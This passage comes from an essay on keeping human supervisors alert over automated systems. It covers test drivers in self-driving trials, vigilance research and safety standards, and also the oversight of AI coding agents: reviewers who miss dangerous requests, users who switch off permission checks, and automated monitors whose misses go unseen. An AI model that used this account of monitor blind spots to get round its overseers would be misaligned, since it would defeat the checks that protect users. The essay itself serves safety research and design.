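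More information also gives people more to read, and they can look at the decisive reading without understanding it, as some of the engineering students did. People who could see the log still let through a third of unsafe requests.

### Back-up that does not depend on the supervisor

Automatic emergency braking works even if the driver is asleep. The IIHS found that cars with it ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without it. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced collisions with them by about a quarter, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. Volvo's simulations suggest that its standard system would have saved Herzberg, and Uber left that system on when it resumed testing.

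A back-up of this sort also produces evidence that does not depend on the supervisor's attention. Each time it brakes, the log records a hazard that neither the driving system nor the operator dealt with in time. A developer who counts these entries learns something about how often both fail together, which the supervisor's own list of catches leaves out. Some of the entries will be false alarms, so someone has to review the recordings.

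The back-up must work in circumstances where the main system fails. If both rely on the same camera, both will miss what it misses. Separate sensors cost more and can cause interference, and interference was one of Uber's reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Operators may also rely on the back-up. The Volvo drivers who waited for the car to act would have had some justification if they had known that it would eventually brake. Because the back-up seldom has to act, its faults can go unnoticed for a long time unless someone tests it on a schedule.

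Software developers can limit the damage from failures that a reviewer misses. For example, an agent can work on a copy of the data, with a cap on spending and no means of deleting backups. These limits work no matter how tired the reviewer is, but they restrict what the developer can learn about how the agent would behave without them.

### Fewer requests, and checks by machine

Checking a thousand requests to find one dangerous one is a vigilance task, but a filter could make it more like ordinary judgement. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a filter passes on only the riskiest 1 per cent, which include nine in ten of the dangerous ones. For every 1,000 requests, the reviewer now sees ten, about one in 11 of them dangerous, and has far more time for each decision. In picture searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about half as large a share of the targets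 at that frequency as when one picture in 100 contained a target. The reviewer never sees the remaining tenth of the dangerous requests, so the filter's mistakes now matter most.

Some designers want to slow reviewers down instead. Mitchell and colleagues call for "strategic points of friction", moments when the software makes the user stop and think. They also note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so one kind of friction would be to ask the reviewer what she expects the agent to do before showing her what it proposes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar devices in a decision task with AI advice. The devices were better than explanations at reducing people's reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. Users of a coding agent can switch such a device off, as they already do with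 the permission checks in a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions.

Machines can also check the work before a person does, but the person may then check it less well. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* with people who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others examined boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects. People working after it found 3.3 of these on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Those working after the robot seemed to search just as much of each board, so the researchers suspect that they looked with less mental effort.

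A robot can still improve inspection despite that loss. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 defects and the person finds 66 per cent of the other ten, as in the experiment. Together they find about 97, whereas a person working alone at the better rate would find 84. A developer who measured only the inspector's performance would wrongly conclude that the robot had made inspection worse, but one who measured only the total would not notice that the inspector's check was close to becoming a formality.

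#### Who watches the monitor

An automated monitor may only move the inattention to whoever watches the monitor. Human testers refused 13.6 per cent of a set of dangerous commands, and Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a million commands contain 1,000 dangerous ones, of which reviewers like those testers would let through 864 and the check would let through 110. A person who reviewed everything the check allowed would meet a dangerous command about once in 9,000, compared with once in 1,000 for the original reviewer, and would probably catch almost none. The check would still reduce the number of dangerous commands that get through by nearly nine-tenths.

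So the inattention moves, but in this example to a place where it does less harm. That conclusion depends on the 89 per cent figure, which came from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. A monitor may do much worse on subtle ones, and if it uses the same kind of model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes. An update to either could also lower the rate without any visible sign.

The person in charge of a monitor should therefore spend her time testing it instead of watching its output. Each week she can plant dangerous commands of many types and count how many the monitor stops. Since she knows where they are, she does not have to stay alert for rare events. She can also read a random sample of what the monitor allowed. Both jobs produce a number that her manager can ask for, and a missing number is easier to notice than a lapse of attention. However, companies may become complacent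 too, and stop paying for the tests after a year in which nothing has changed.

### Standards for test operators

Published guidance for test operators concentrates on selecting, training and overseeing them. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, known as J3018, covers training in-vehicle test drivers and testing prototypes of Levels 3 to 5 on public roads. The current edition, from December 2020, describes its guidance as preliminary. For this edition, SAE International incorporated the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers, and raised the document from an information report to a recommended practice. The consortium is an industry group.

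The British counterpart is PAS 1884, BSI's *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021). It adds skills tests and refresher courses so that an operator's competence does not depend on a single initial course. A companion BSI specification, PAS 1881, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, covers the safety case. Under PAS 1881, operators should be able to intervene well enough to be "relied upon as a safety mitigation".

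The consortium calls its advice a "best practice", which suggests that the advice draws mainly on companies' own experience. Companies have learned a good deal from testing, but their field experience, like any record of supervised operation, includes few lapses of attention that didn't end in a crash or a complaint.

Of the remedies in the guidance, oversight has the best experimental support, provided each operator knows that someone will check her own performance. Refresher courses that include surprise failures have some support. Skills tests only show whether an operator can take over when she expects to. Vasquez could clearly do that, since she took control within three seconds of an alert on her last drive. The evidence for selection is little more than weak correlations between questionnaires and monitoring. Classroom training, on which companies probably spend the most effort, did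 not reduce crashes on Volvo's track.

The guidance also does not cover people who supervise several cars from a control room. J3018 excludes remote driving, and PAS 1884 covers operators outside the vehicle only if they can see it. Control-room supervisors have a harder monitoring task than test operators, with more screens and less warning.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Size of effect | Main weakness |
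|---|---|---|---|
| Second supervisor | Laboratory experiments | No gain when only the team's result counted; a gain when each person expected feedback | Partners make less effort; no published trial in test cars |
| Gaze and hand alerts | Test track; month-long road study | Eyes on the road 93% of the time against 76%; 28% still hit the obstacle | People learn the limits; misses a driver who looks and waits |
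| Shorter watches | Laboratory vigilance tests | Misses of 16% in the first half-hour against 28% in the fourth | Cannot restore attention lost over months |
| Planted failures during work | Laboratory searches; airport practice | Bursts with feedback kept detection up when targets became rare | Real failures may not resemble planted ones |
| Failures met in training | One experiment with 24 students | 18% missed the first silent alarm, against 80% after a warning only | Did not carry over to other types of failure |
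| Varying reliability | Flight simulations | 82% of failures caught against 33% | Makes a good system worse |
| Handing the task back | Flight simulations | More failures caught after ten minutes of manual work; no gain from switching by brain waves | Costs test time; nobody has tested it over months |
| Training and instruction | Test track; simulations | Little or none | Teaches what to look for without keeping people looking |
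| Showing raw data | Simulator; approval experiment | Unsafe approvals down from 55% to 33% | People must read it and understand it |
| Independent emergency braking | Crash records; simulation | About half as many rear-end collisions | May share blind spots with the main system |
| Automated check on an agent | One company's test | 89% of dangerous commands blocked, against 14% by people | Its own misses are silent, and someone must keep testing it |
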